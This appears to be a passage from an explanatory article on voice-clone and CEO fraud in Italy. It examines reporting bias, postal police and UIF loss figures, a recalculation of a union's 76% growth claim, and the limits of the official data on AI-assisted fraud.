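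Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts with ordinary calls and succeed in 1% of them, and make another 100 with cloned voices and succeed in 5%. Newspapers could report ten frauds without AI and five with it. A reader who saw only those fifteen cases might conclude that AI was the less dangerous method, although it made each attempt five times as likely to succeed.

The bias can also go the other way. A cloned voice makes a better story than a lookalike email address, so journalists may report more of the AI cases. Companies have a reason to mention AI too, because falling for an advanced technology is less embarrassing than falling for an ordinary email.

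Most failed attempts are never made public. In a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, a US-based body for corporate finance staff, 74% of companies said fraudsters had targeted their executives in this way in 2025, up from 63% in 2024, according to the Corriere article relayed by Zazoom. If Italian companies have had an even roughly similar experience, the few cases in the newspapers are a tiny fraction of the attempts. The survey figures don't separate attempts that used AI from the rest.

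A useful study would collect fraud attempts from many companies, including failed ones, and record whether each target heard a familiar voice and when they became suspicious. Banks could do this without naming anyone. It would still be hard to separate the voice's effect from the gang's skill, because fraudsters who take the trouble to clone a voice may also prepare better documents and choose their targets more carefully.

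### How much fraud of this kind is there in Italy?

Italy's postal police, who handle online crime, recorded more than €269 million of losses from technology-assisted fraud in 2025, according to the UIF. CEO fraud is only part of that total, which also includes false investments, romance scams and other kinds of fraud.

The bank employees' union FABI used postal police data to calculate that digital fraud had grown by 76%, from €152 million to €269 million, according to Zazoom's extract from Corriere, which doesn't give the period. FABI (2025) put online scams at €114.4 million and computer fraud at €38.5 million in 2022, almost €153 million in total, so the increase probably took three years, from 2022 to 2025. The corresponding total for 2024 was about €229 million. If the categories stayed the same, losses grew by about 17% in 2025, which is fast but much less alarming than 76%.

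Reports of suspicious transactions have risen faster. The UIF linked just over 9,000 of them to fraud in 2021 and more than 30,000 in 2025. Banks reporting more readily may explain some of this increase, and the UIF's notice warns them against filing reports merely to protect themselves. But Italian investigators' requests for help tracing and recovering money abroad also rose by more than half in 2025, and that increase is harder to explain by banks' caution.

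There is no official total for 2026 yet. In June the UIF wrote only that the number of suspicious transaction reports was still rising. The Milan cases could distort the total, because the three banks sent about €121 million to fraudsters, 45% of all the losses recorded in 2025. If the police count the full amounts, the total could rise by almost half even if losses from every other kind of fraud stayed the same.

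The official figures also leave out a lot. The UIF cites an Interpol estimate of more than $400 billion in worldwide fraud losses for 2025. Italy produces about 2% of the world's economic output, but its recorded losses are less than 0.1% of that estimate. This is probably because victims don't report most frauds, or because Interpol counts much more than the postal police do.

None of these figures shows how often fraudsters used AI. The UIF reports that criminals have begun to use generative AI and deepfakes, but it doesn't count the cases.
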